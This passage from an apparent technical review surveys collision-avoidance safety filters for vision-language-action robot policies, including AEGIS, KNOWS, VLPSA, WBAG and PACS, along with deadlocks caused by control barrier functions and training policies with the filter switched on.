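*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a collision filter called AEGIS to existing VLAs without retraining them. AEGIS, which *SafeDojo* ran for comparison, can change how the gripper moves and turns. *VLSA* tests it mainly on π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

### From an instruction to a corrected motion

Suppose a robot is told to move a bowl from the stove to a plate, and a milk carton stands in between. Before the arm moves, AEGIS sends the instruction and a camera image to GLM-4.5V, a general vision-language model, and asks which object is most likely to get in the way. Another network, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the carton in the image. Depth cameras in front of and behind the scene turn the pixels in the box into 3D points. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the center, keeps the largest cluster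 and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Another ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper.

After that, each control step is pure geometry. AEGIS maintains an imaginary plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the gap between this plane and the carton's ellipsoid:

h = n · (c_carton − c_gripper) − r_gripper(n) − r_carton(n)

Here n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the plane, the two c's are the ellipsoids' centers, and r(n) is how far an ellipsoid extends from its center in direction n. If h is positive, the plane separates the ellipsoids. If the centers are 25 cm apart along n and the ellipsoids extend 12 cm and 8 cm in that direction, h is 25 − 12 − 8 = 5 cm.

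A quadratic program then finds the motion closest to the policy's that meets the CBF condition. Hu and colleagues set α to 10 per second, so the gripper may approach the carton at up to 10h. In their model, a command of 1 along one axis moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s, so AEGIS doesn't slow a head-on approach at that speed until the gap shrinks to 2 cm. At 1 cm, it halves the speed. The program can also tilt the plane, which lets the gripper pass closer to the carton than a fixed plane would allow.

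Solving the program takes 0.356 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, less than 2% of the control cycle. This excludes the time taken by the networks that found the carton. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a similar pair of networks on a laptop took about 1.15 seconds to name the hazard and 0.46 seconds to locate it. A robot that acts 20 times a second cannot wait that long at every step, so AEGIS looks for the obstacle once, at the start, and assumes it doesn't move.

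### Tests in SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding obstacles to 16 tasks from the LIBERO simulator. Each task has one version with the obstacle close to the target object and another with it farther away, in the arm's path. Each version has 50 randomized episodes, for a total of 1,600. The benchmark's code records a collision if the obstacle moves by more than a millimeter, even if the robot only pushed something else into it.

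| Policy | Collision avoided | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, gripper moves but does not turn | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| The same with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, full range of motion | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| The same with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter raised task success because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked its target. When an obstacle stood next to the milk it had to pick up, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every episode and never finished the task. With AEGIS, it avoided the obstacle in 78% of episodes and finished the task in 74%. But in the longest tasks, with the full range of motion, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, and *SafeDojo* reports a larger drop with the same filter.

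A higher success rate is also weak evidence of safety. With an obstacle beside the chocolate pudding, AEGIS raised success from 6% to 92%, but the robot still disturbed the obstacle in 68% of episodes. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Franka arm with two tasks, but present the results as video, without collision counts.

### What the barrier guarantees

The mathematics guarantees that two ellipsoids which start apart will never overlap, as long as the program finds a solution at every step. This protects the real carton only if the ellipsoids enclose the real carton and gripper, the carton doesn't move, and the arm executes the filtered velocity exactly. The filter must also correct the velocity continuously, but AEGIS does so only 20 times a second.

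AEGIS does not protect an object that the vision-language model did not name, because that object has no ellipsoid. It also does not protect anything from the robot's elbow. If the cameras place the carton 5 cm too far to the left, the gripper can knock it over while h stays positive, because AEGIS computes h from the estimated ellipsoid. Positive h values in a log are therefore evidence that the filter did its calculation correctly, but not that the robot avoided the carton.

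Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mostly to perception errors: the model names the wrong object, the detector misplaces it, or trimming the point cloud makes the ellipsoid too small. They also mention the unprotected parts of the arm. Agarwal removed the perception errors by giving a similar filter the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. With only the gripper protected, the robot still disturbed the hazard in 21.94% of episodes, so perception explains only some of the failures.

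The filter still helps when the ellipsoid is slightly misplaced. It kept 92% of its benefit when Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid by 2.5 cm, and 73% at 5 cm. The camera-based estimate had a median error of 2.1 cm.

### Obstacles that move

A filter that locates obstacles only once is of little use in a kitchen where people move things. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the search fast enough to repeat at every step by reading the robot's target from the VLA itself. A VLA contains hundreds of attention heads, components that determine which parts of the image influence the next action. Park and colleagues recorded all of π0.5's heads during four episodes and chose the one that focused most strongly on the object the robot was about to grasp or the place where it was about to put it down.

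The filter, KNOWS, adds up this head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, KNOWS classifies it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it classifies every object as an obstacle, including the one the robot should pick up.

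Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds and replaces the external vision-language model. KNOWS still tracks objects with a separate network trained to outline them in these scenes. The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle. The policy takes another 30 milliseconds on average, so the two have to run in parallel.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, each sliding between two points in 1.5 seconds. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot had collisions in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with a filter that, like AEGIS, treated the obstacle as fixed at its starting position, and 27% with KNOWS. When the obstacles stood still, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter, at 27% compared with 21%, but the simulator gave the fixed filter the obstacle's true outline.

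KNOWS is weak as an independent check because it identifies the target from the attention of the policy it is supposed to guard against, so the two can fail together. If the policy reaches for a wine glass instead of the cup, its attention is likely to be on the glass, and KNOWS will exempt the glass from protection. Park and colleagues also found that attention to the correct object early in an episode predicts success. A randomly chosen successful episode had more of it than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. They take this as a sign that better policies will make better filters, which is plausible, but the finding also means that the filter has the worst information when the policy is going wrong. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin and do not claim a formal certificate.

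Agarwal kept the external model to name the hazard at the start, then followed the hazard with optical flow, a classical technique that tracks small patches of an image from frame to frame. Each update takes 3.1 milliseconds and runs every fifth step. Over six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary one, the share of episodes with a collision was 65.62% without a filter, 35.74% with AEGIS and 27.27% with Agarwal's filter. Task success barely changed, at 62.93% without Agarwal's filter and 61.38% with it. When a person carried the hazard across the path of a small physical arm, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones.

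The tracker assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and does not turn much. This holds for a bottle slid across the table, but not for one that someone picks up.

### The rest of the arm

Agarwal's filter also covers more of the robot. It places one ellipsoid on the gripper, one on the wrist and three along the forearm, and each adds one constraint to the quadratic program. With stationary hazards, collisions occurred in 25.19% of episodes, down from 31.31% when the filter protected only the gripper. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected.

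Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, cover the whole arm and do without ellipsoids. Their software divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free space:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

Because f is negative everywhere, h is positive in free space, and h is also smooth enough to serve as a barrier. In two dimensions, the same equation gives the height of a sheet pinned down at its edges and pushed up from below. The filter enforces the CBF condition at several hundred points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between the points to cover the gaps. When the robot grasps an object, the software adds points on it, so the filter also keeps a carried bottle from hitting the shelf.

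A grid of 1 cm cells over the whole workspace takes 262 milliseconds to process. Wilkinson and colleagues use 1 cm cells only around the task and 3 cm cells elsewhere, which cuts the time to 8.5 milliseconds. In their test, a real Franka arm moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive at every point on the arm.

Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, also protect the whole arm and the held object, but they fit a smooth shape to each object. They changed the scoring as well. SafeLIBERO checks one designated obstacle per scene, whereas they count an episode as unsafe if any object that the task does not involve moves by more than a centimeter. All three teams reran AEGIS for comparison:

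| New filter | Collision avoided: no filter / AEGIS / new | Task completed without collision: no filter / AEGIS / new |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-link, stationary hazards | 16.6% / 69.3% / 73.0% | 15.1% / 49.8% / 51.7% |
| VLPSA | 23.1% / 73.0% / 91.2% | 18.3% / 54.4% / 52.1% |
| WBAG | 21.3% / 70.9% / 97.4% | 19.0% / 51.1% / 59.4% |

The three teams define a collision differently, so the new filters' scores are not directly comparable. But AEGIS avoided collisions in about 70% of episodes each time, close to the 68.9% that Hu and colleagues reported, so their main result holds up.

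VLPSA had two thirds fewer collisions than AEGIS but did not complete more tasks safely. Including unsafe completions, the robot finished 55.5% of its tasks with VLPSA and 68.1% with AEGIS, so many of the tasks in which VLPSA prevented a collision went unfinished. WBAG did better, with more safe completions than AEGIS and nearly the same overall success rate. Without protection for the held object, both filters' collision avoidance rates fell sharply, to 76.7% for VLPSA and 77.5% for WBAG. WBAG's guarantee can fail at the moment of grasping, because the newly held object may already be too close to something else.

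### Learned perception beneath the geometry

Each of these filters depends on identifying which objects the robot may touch. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to pick out the one object to avoid. VLPSA treats everything as an obstacle, then uses a network that recognizes the target to clear it from the map. A mistake at this stage changes what the guarantee covers, and average scores can hide it. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 episodes, the model gave a plausible but wrong name and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44%, the same as with the correct names.

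The highest scores in the table come from tests that skip this stage. Wilkinson and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with true labels, and Zhen and colleagues took the identities of the target and destination from the simulator. This is a sensible way to compare geometric methods, but a home robot will have no simulator to supply this information. The 97.4% measures how well WBAG avoids objects when given correct information about what it may touch.

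The filters also differ in what they do when no motion meets the constraints. KNOWS stops the arm. WBAG allows a violation but penalizes it heavily in the quadratic program. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original action, so it offers no protection in these cases. Stopping is the better default near people, although it does not help if the obstacle is moving toward the arm.

One way to deal with perception errors is to include them in the guarantee, as *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) does for mobile robots. The method measures the detector's errors on a set of known examples and enlarges each obstacle's ellipsoid until it contains the true obstacle with a chosen probability. At 95%, up to one obstacle in twenty may still stick out of its ellipsoid. The method also doesn't cover obstacles that the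 detector misses entirely, because they have no ellipsoid to enlarge.

A filter with this correction offers a probability estimated from data, as does a tested policy like SafeVLA. The filter's advantage is that engineers can test its parts separately. Agarwal could replace the camera's estimate with the true shape and count how many collisions that prevented, whereas nobody can make the same substitution inside a trained policy.

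## When the filter and the policy work against each other

In *SafeDojo*'s tests, the AEGIS filter prevented collisions, but the robot finished fewer tasks. A filter can cause such losses by misjudging the scene, but even a filter that works correctly can make a task fail. It can cancel the policy's motion and leave the robot stuck, or push the robot into situations the policy never learned to handle. In theory, filtering need not reduce performance, but only if the policy suits the filter, and most policies are trained without one.

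### A robot that stops short of its goal

A robot is moving across a floor toward a goal at (0, 0), with distances in meters. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centered at (−3, 0). A simple policy steers the robot straight toward the goal and slows it as it gets closer, proposing the velocity (−x, −y) at position (x, y). The robot comes from the left and touches the obstacle at (−4, 0), where the policy proposes (4, 0), straight through the obstacle.

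A suitable CBF is h = (x + 3)² + y² − 1, which is zero on the obstacle's edge and positive outside it. If the robot moves at velocity (v_x, v_y), h changes at the rate

dh/dt = 2(x + 3) v_x + 2y v_y

At (−4, 0) this equals −2v_x. Since h is already zero there, the filter must keep it from falling, so v_x must be zero or negative. The permitted velocity nearest to (4, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops and stays there until something moves it. This is the same deadlock the cart reached in front of the person.

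A small push is enough to free the robot. If it shifts 10 cm sideways along the edge, to about (−3.995, 0.1), the policy proposes a velocity of (3.995, −0.1). The filter removes only the part of this velocity that points into the obstacle, which leaves about (0.03, 0.30). The robot slides away from the center line at 0.3 m/s, even though the policy proposed moving slightly back toward it. Its speed along the edge is 3 sin φ, where φ is the angle it has covered around the obstacle from the stuck point, so it speeds up as it goes. After about 109 degrees, the straight line to the goal no longer crosses the obstacle and the filter stops intervening. Even a shift of 1 cm frees the robot in just under two seconds.

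Control theorists call a stuck point of this kind an undesired equilibrium. This one is a saddle point, so only robots arriving along one exact line end up there. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the only stuck point is a saddle and α is large enough, the robot still reaches the goal from every starting position except those on a curve. The proof covers linear systems moving in a plane around a round or elliptical obstacle. On a real robot, vibration and sensor noise would usually supply the sideways push, so a saddle point delays the robot but rarely prevents it from finishing the task.

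### Stuck points that attract

Other stuck points pull in robots from a whole region of the floor. To get one in the same example, let the policy correct sideways errors k times as strongly as forward ones, so that it proposes (−x, −ky). The speed along the edge becomes

sin φ × (3 − (k − 1) cos φ)

Close to the stuck point, this is roughly (4 − k) φ, so a displaced robot slides away as before if k is below 4 and slides back if k is above 4. With k = 7, the robot returns to (−4, 0) from anywhere on the edge within 60 degrees on either side, so a small push no longer frees it.

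The policy also steers robots into this trap. Under the policy alone, a robot that starts at (−8, 5) would be within 4 cm of the center line by x = −4. On an empty floor, the policy reaches the goal from every starting position. Its strong sideways correction becomes harmful only when the robot has to leave the center line to get past something.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) give general conditions for these cases, and their formula yields the same threshold of 4 here. They prove that a filter of this type can create stuck points only on the edge of the safe set. In the simplest case, where the robot can move in any direction, these are places where the policy's proposed motion points straight into the obstacle. α affects neither where these points are nor whether they attract the robot. If an engineer raised α to make the filter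 more permissive, a robot that had been getting stuck in front of an obstacle would still stop at the same spot, only sooner.

For a single obstacle of limited size in the plane, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of stuck points is normally odd, with one more saddle than attracting points. With k = 7 there are three: the attracting point at (−4, 0) and a saddle 60 degrees to each side. If the robot's velocity depends smoothly on its position, some starting positions must separate the robots that pass on the left from those that pass on the right, so at least one stuck point is unavoidable and the best possible outcome is a single saddle.

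The obstacle's shape also matters. Mestres and colleagues simulated a peanut-shaped obstacle and found that the robot gets trapped in the dent even when its policy heads straight for the goal. They also studied a U-shaped obstacle, using a system with two state variables and one control input. There they found an attracting stuck point that remains under every linear policy that can reach the goal when there is no obstacle. A nonlinear policy might still avoid it. In three dimensions, a filtered robot can also circle along an obstacle's surface forever.

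The engineer has to test the policy and the filter together, because tests of the policy alone would not reveal any of this. For a robot that can move in any direction in the plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that two linear policies can approach the goal at the same rates when there are no obstacles, yet the filter gives one an attracting stuck point and the other only a saddle.

### Training the attracting points away

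Since the policy determines which kind of stuck point appears, one remedy is to change the policy. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, do this by simulating the robot with the filter running and adjusting the policy until it reaches the goal. Their policy is a small matrix of gains K that proposes the velocity −Kx, where x is now the whole position vector. In each round of training, the software simulates 512 runs from random safe positions and scores each one:

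loss = ‖x(T)‖² + 0.1 ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt

The first term is the squared distance from the goal at the final time T, and the integral adds up the squared distance along the way. Both are large when the robot gets stuck. The filter's correction has an explicit formula, so the software can calculate how a small change in each gain would affect the loss and adjust the gains to lower it. It also adjusts α and the weights that determine which permitted velocity is nearest to the policy's proposal. A constraint on every update ensures that the policy could still reach the goal without the filter, so an engineer can stop training at any time and keep a working policy.

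Chen and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings. In a round room, the original policy had two stuck points on the wall, one of them attracting, and after training they observed none. With one round obstacle, training removed the attracting point, and the paths suggested that only one unstable point remained, which is the best possible result in theory. In a room with five elliptical obstacles, the original policy had three attracting points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable points remained, and the robot reached the goal from every starting position they sampled.

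The robots in these tests are points that move at whatever velocity the computer commands, and the method applies only to linear systems with linear policies. A VLA's proposals depend on camera images as well as position, so nobody can list its stuck points by solving an equation, and the evidence about its conflicts with filters comes from running it.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar situations

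Most VLAs learn by imitation. People guide a robot through a task many times, and the policy learns to output the actions they chose in each situation. The demonstrations usually follow similar, direct paths, so the policy learns little about what to do elsewhere. When a filter pushes the arm around a box, the arm can end up in a position that appears in none of the demonstrations. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, because the situations the robot meets no longer follow the distribution of the training data.

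In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this conflict hurts performance on a real Franka arm. The robot had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle stood on the direct path to the goal. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with a filter modeled on AEGIS.

Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The first 50 were the same for all policies, and the other 150 came in three versions. The ordinary demonstrations took the direct path, with an obstacle in view but not in the way. The varied ones took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle blocking them. In the avoidance demonstrations, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the demonstrator passed above it or to its left or right. Huang and colleagues ran each combination 20 times. The table gives the share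 of runs in which the robot completed the task.

| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With both models, the robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in no run with it. But π0.5, trained on ordinary demonstrations, completed only 2 of 40 runs with the filter (1 of 20 on each task), down from 15 of 40 without it. That drop is very unlikely to be chance. A buyer who counts any collision as a failure would still prefer the filtered robot, since its safe completions rose from zero to two, but neither version is worth buying.

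GR00T performed much better with the filter. Its success rate rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task, a difference of one run, and fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ so much. The result does show that a filter's effect on task success depends partly on the policy, because the same correction method left one policy nearly useless while GR00T still succeeded in 40% of runs.

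They attribute the failures to unfamiliar states, but the robot may also have been stuck, as in the earlier example. A policy trained only on direct paths keeps proposing motion toward the obstacle, and a filter that cancels this motion can hold the arm in place. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. Varied demonstrations would help with both problems, because a policy that has learned to approach from the side will sometimes propose the sideways motion that frees the arm.

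### What the varied demonstrations changed

Huang and colleagues support their choice of data with a short proof. They measure how much two distributions of states differ by adding up the differences in probability over all states, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. If a share β of the demonstrations is varied and the rest ordinary, then

distance(mixture, filtered) ≤ (1 − β) × distance(ordinary, filtered) + β × distance(varied, filtered)

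Here "filtered" means the states the robot visits when the filter is running. In the experiment, β, the weight on the varied demonstrations, is 150/200, or 0.75. If the ordinary demonstrations were at a distance of 1.6 from the filtered states and the varied ones at 0.8, the mixture would be at a distance of at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0.

The proof assumes that varied demonstrations resemble the filtered states more than ordinary ones do. An engineer would want to know whether this is true, but Huang and colleagues do not measure these distances. The proof also treats the filtered states as fixed, although a retrained policy proposes different actions and so triggers the filter in different states. The experiments are better evidence. When the robot faced obstacles of new sizes, types or positions, both kinds of added demonstrations beat the ordinary ones by at least 20 percentage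 points in every setting. With two obstacles, or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one, π0.5 completed at least 55% of runs after either kind of training, compared with 0% and 5% after ordinary training.

The benefit came more from variety than from quantity. With the number of demonstrations held constant, success on the sponge task rose as demonstrators used more ways around the obstacle. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still reached 60% and 50% success with the two new kinds of data, compared with 5% with ordinary data. Some of the skill carried over between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

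A developer might hope that a policy with this training no longer needs the filter. Huang and colleagues checked by switching the filter off for π0.5 on the sponge task:

| Collision-free runs | Filter on | Filter off, familiar obstacles | Filter off, unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Avoidance demonstrations | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Oddly, the policy trained on examples of people avoiding obstacles hit them more often than the one trained only on different routes. The difference of three runs in each column may be chance, but it suggests that some of the safety without the filter came from roundabout paths that happened to miss the obstacle, rather than from recognizing the obstacle as something to avoid. These robots needed the filter to be safe and the extra training to be useful, which weakens the claim that a developer can add a filter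 to a finished policy without retraining it.

### Braking along the planned path

Another way to keep the robot in familiar situations is to change only its speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called PACS that always keeps the arm on the path the policy chose. It slows or stops the arm, then lets it continue when the way is clear.

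The policies in their tests output a series of actions at a time, called a chunk. PACS joins these actions into a path through all the intended positions and calculates the fastest motion along it that the arm's joints can manage. Up to a thousand times a second, it computes where a nearby person could be in the next moments, given limits on human speed and acceleration and on measurement error. It compares this region with the space the arm would sweep if it took one more step and then braked along the same path. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking maneuver that passed the check.

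For tasks that require touch, such as taking a block from someone's hand, PACS can permit contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The limit was 0.265 joules for a hand free to move, 0.014 joules for one the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules near the eye. Römer and colleagues also gave their real-world policies only images and joint angles, not speeds. The policy therefore receives much the same input whether the arm is moving slowly or fast, so braking does not itself create an unfamiliar situation.

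In one test by Römer and colleagues, a real arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. Over 30 runs, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with PACS and 43% with a CBF filter. They also plotted the arm's paths over the region covered by the training data. The CBF filter often pushed the arm out of this region, and the policy struggled to recover, whereas PACS kept the arm inside. These plots are more direct evidence of distribution shift than the success rates.

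Across all the real tasks, success averaged 80% with PACS and 79% without it. The unfiltered robot broke the safety rule at some point in every run. The rule counts a violation whenever the person could have reached a robot that was moving too fast, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the robot hit someone.

The simulated results show a drop in success that this comparison misses. On three standard manipulation tasks with a ball moving across the table, average success was 4% with the CBF filter and 69% with the version of PACS that forbids contact. With PACS's braking switched off it was 70%, so braking made almost no difference. But the policy's usual controller, without any of PACS's software, reached 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint angles, a conversion PACS needs to plan its path. The loss was serious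 in the most precise task, where success fell from 74% to 34% without any braking.

Braking works when the obstacle will move away by itself. For example, when a person takes a block and withdraws their hand, the arm can continue. If a box is blocking the path, the arm waits for as long as the policy keeps choosing that path. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work on replanning. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection that braking cannot provide another route when the planned one is blocked, as it was in all of their runs.

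With the round obstacle and the policy that heads straight for the goal, a CBF filter strands only the robots that start exactly on the center line behind the obstacle. A filter that only brakes strands every robot whose straight path crosses the obstacle. Those robots start in a wedge about 39 degrees wide as seen from the goal. But the braking filter never sends a robot anywhere the policy did not plan to go. A kitchen robot will meet both hands that are soon withdrawn and boxes that have been abandoned, so it needs some way to tell which obstacles are worth waiting for.

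### Learned barriers and the policies beneath them

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the choice of policy affected how often the robot finished its task but not how often it hit the obstacle. The filter prevented every collision in 240 runs, with two VLAs and three sets of demonstrations. Its barrier came from a geometric formula. When the barrier is a neural network, how well the filter keeps the robot safe can also depend on the policy.

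*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains such a barrier from recorded safe and unsafe runs. Training pushes the network's output up in states labeled safe and down in states labeled unsafe, and penalizes violations of the CBF condition. Like a policy, the network is unreliable in situations missing from its data and may rate an unknown state as very safe. Tabbara and Sibai therefore add a penalty on high values in states that randomly chosen actions would reach. The filter then tends to keep the robot in states covered by the training data.

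The barrier was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, using only overhead images. One policy is a hand-written controller that heads for the goal, and the other two imitate recorded runs. Each result below comes from 50 runs.

| Policy | No filter: success, collisions | Ordinary learned barrier | Barrier with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | not reported | 34%, 20% | 58%, 4% |
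| Imitates all runs | 98%, 36% | 68%, 6% | 86%, 0% |
| Imitates safe runs only | 92%, 22% | 78%, 16% | 94%, 0% |

With the same improved barrier, success ranged from 58% to 94% depending on the policy. Collisions differed by only two runs, but with the ordinary barrier the collision rate ranged from 6% to 20%. Tabbara and Sibai explain that a learned barrier without formal verification will often violate the CBF condition for some state-action pairs, and the policy determines which pairs come up. A policy that imitates the recorded runs probably stays closer to the barrier's training data. When the robot received its exact position instead of images, both barriers prevented all collisions with all three policies, so the barrier's dependence on the policy matters most when its task is harder.

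A learned filter can make a robot less safe. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, Tabbara and Sibai scaled the safety cost so that values below 1 were acceptable. A policy that imitated all recorded runs had a cost of 2.26 without a filter and 5.05 with the ordinary learned barrier. The improved barrier lowered the average cost over five policies from 1.49 to 0.59, but individual policies ranged from 0.03 to 1.40, so at least one still exceeded the limit.

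With a learned barrier, the teams that build the policy and the filter can no longer work independently, because every policy update requires repeating the safety tests, even if the filter has not changed.

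## Training a policy with the filter switched on

An engineer can run the filter during training, so that the policy learns by trial and error what it can achieve when the filter corrects some of its commands. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions a robot trained this way performs as well as the best policy that never causes a failure. The theorem extends Hsu and colleagues' result about perfect filters to reinforcement learning, and is the strongest theoretical answer to the complaint that filters inevitably make robots less useful.

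### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues start from a safety-critical Markov decision process. Like the CMDP behind SafeVLA, it asks for the highest expected reward, but it replaces the budget for average harm with an absolute requirement:

maximize E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to P(s_t never enters the failure set) = 1

Here s_t is the state and a_t is the action at step t. A policy that hits a person once in a million episodes does not meet this requirement.

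An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in the largest safe set. In symbols, a perfect filter is a function φ of the state s and the nominal action a that meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever a is.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe one.

The filtered process is the same world with the filter built in. The policy proposes a, the robot executes φ(s, a), and the policy collects the reward for the executed action. The theorem has three parts:

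- Safety: a robot that starts in the safe set stays there throughout training, however bad its policy is.
- Convergence: a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered process.
- Optimality: if the policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return of any safe policy.

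The proof of optimality compares two equations. Let V(s) be the best return available from state s, and s′ the next state. In the safety-critical process only safe actions are allowed:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

In the filtered process the policy may propose anything, but the robot executes φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

As a ranges over all possible actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, because the first condition blocks every unsafe action and the second lets every safe action through. The two equations therefore have the same maximum. Because γ is below 1, they have only one solution, so the best return is the same in both processes. At deployment, the same filter turns the policy's proposals into the same actions as in training, and the robot earns the same return.

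Suppose the cart can move slowly, steadily or fast, for rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and only "fast" is unsafe. The filter replaces "fast" with "slow". A policy trained without the filter learns to choose "fast", so it earns only 1 when the filter is on. A policy trained with the filter on receives only 1 for choosing "fast", so it learns to choose "steady" and earns 2, the most that any safe policy can earn. The team building the policy therefore needs a copy of the filter for training.

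The reckless policy would have earned a reward of 3 without a filter. Safety can still reduce reward, and the theorem shows only that a perfect filter doesn't reduce it further.

### Two tasks for a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, a car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along a circle without crossing the wall. The car's sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute reachability on a grid, so the team trained neural networks to estimate the safety value and to act as the fallback policy.

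They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter switches to the fallback when the estimated safety value is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. Because a stopped car stays safe, a poor fallback makes this filter block safe actions rather than allow unsafe ones.

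The policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a CMDP method. Each method ran with five random seeds. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations during training, and the value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either baseline.

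The filtered policies achieved returns at least as high as the baselines'. On Circle, the rollout-based filter also made training converge faster and gave the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car keeps reaching the wall as it tries to go faster, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. On Goal, where the shortest path often avoids every obstacle, the filter sped up training less.

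These results agree with the theorem but do not test it closely, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task. CPO was also a weak baseline. Its networks had 64 neurons per layer, while the other methods' networks had 256, and on Goal it matched their return only after much longer training. The zero violations also depend on the filter making its predictions in the same simulator the car drives in.

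### A filter that knows only part of the safe set

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is a strong assumption because safety must be certain. If wind gusts follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, a gust strong enough to blow a drone into a wall is always possible, so no state is safe. An engineer therefore has to assume a maximum gust.

Even then, most filters can certify only part of the safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) measures how much this limitation reduces performance. The paper's filter starts with a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe, and a backup policy steers the robot back to this region. The filter certifies a state if a simulation shows that the backup policy can bring the robot back in time without a violation, so a better backup policy lets the filter certify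 more states. The trained policy is optimal among the policies that the filter can certify, and it equals the best safe policy only if the filter can certify that policy.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding line that swings 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the center. The minimum root-mean-square error was about 0.35 m, which would require following the line exactly where allowed and staying at the limit elsewhere. With a hand-designed backup policy, the filter certified 23% of the states tested and the error was 0.97 m. A learned backup policy raised the share to 33% and reduced the error to 0.53 m, about 70% of the way to the minimum.

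In the second test, a drone flew a loop whose top was above a 3 m ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and the position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. Neither version broke a limit in 10,000 episodes of each task. Much of the apparent performance loss from enforcing safety in these tests came from a filter that certified too few states as safe. The method needs exact equations of motion, which are available for a simulated drone but not for a robot handling soft objects.

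### The same filter at both stages

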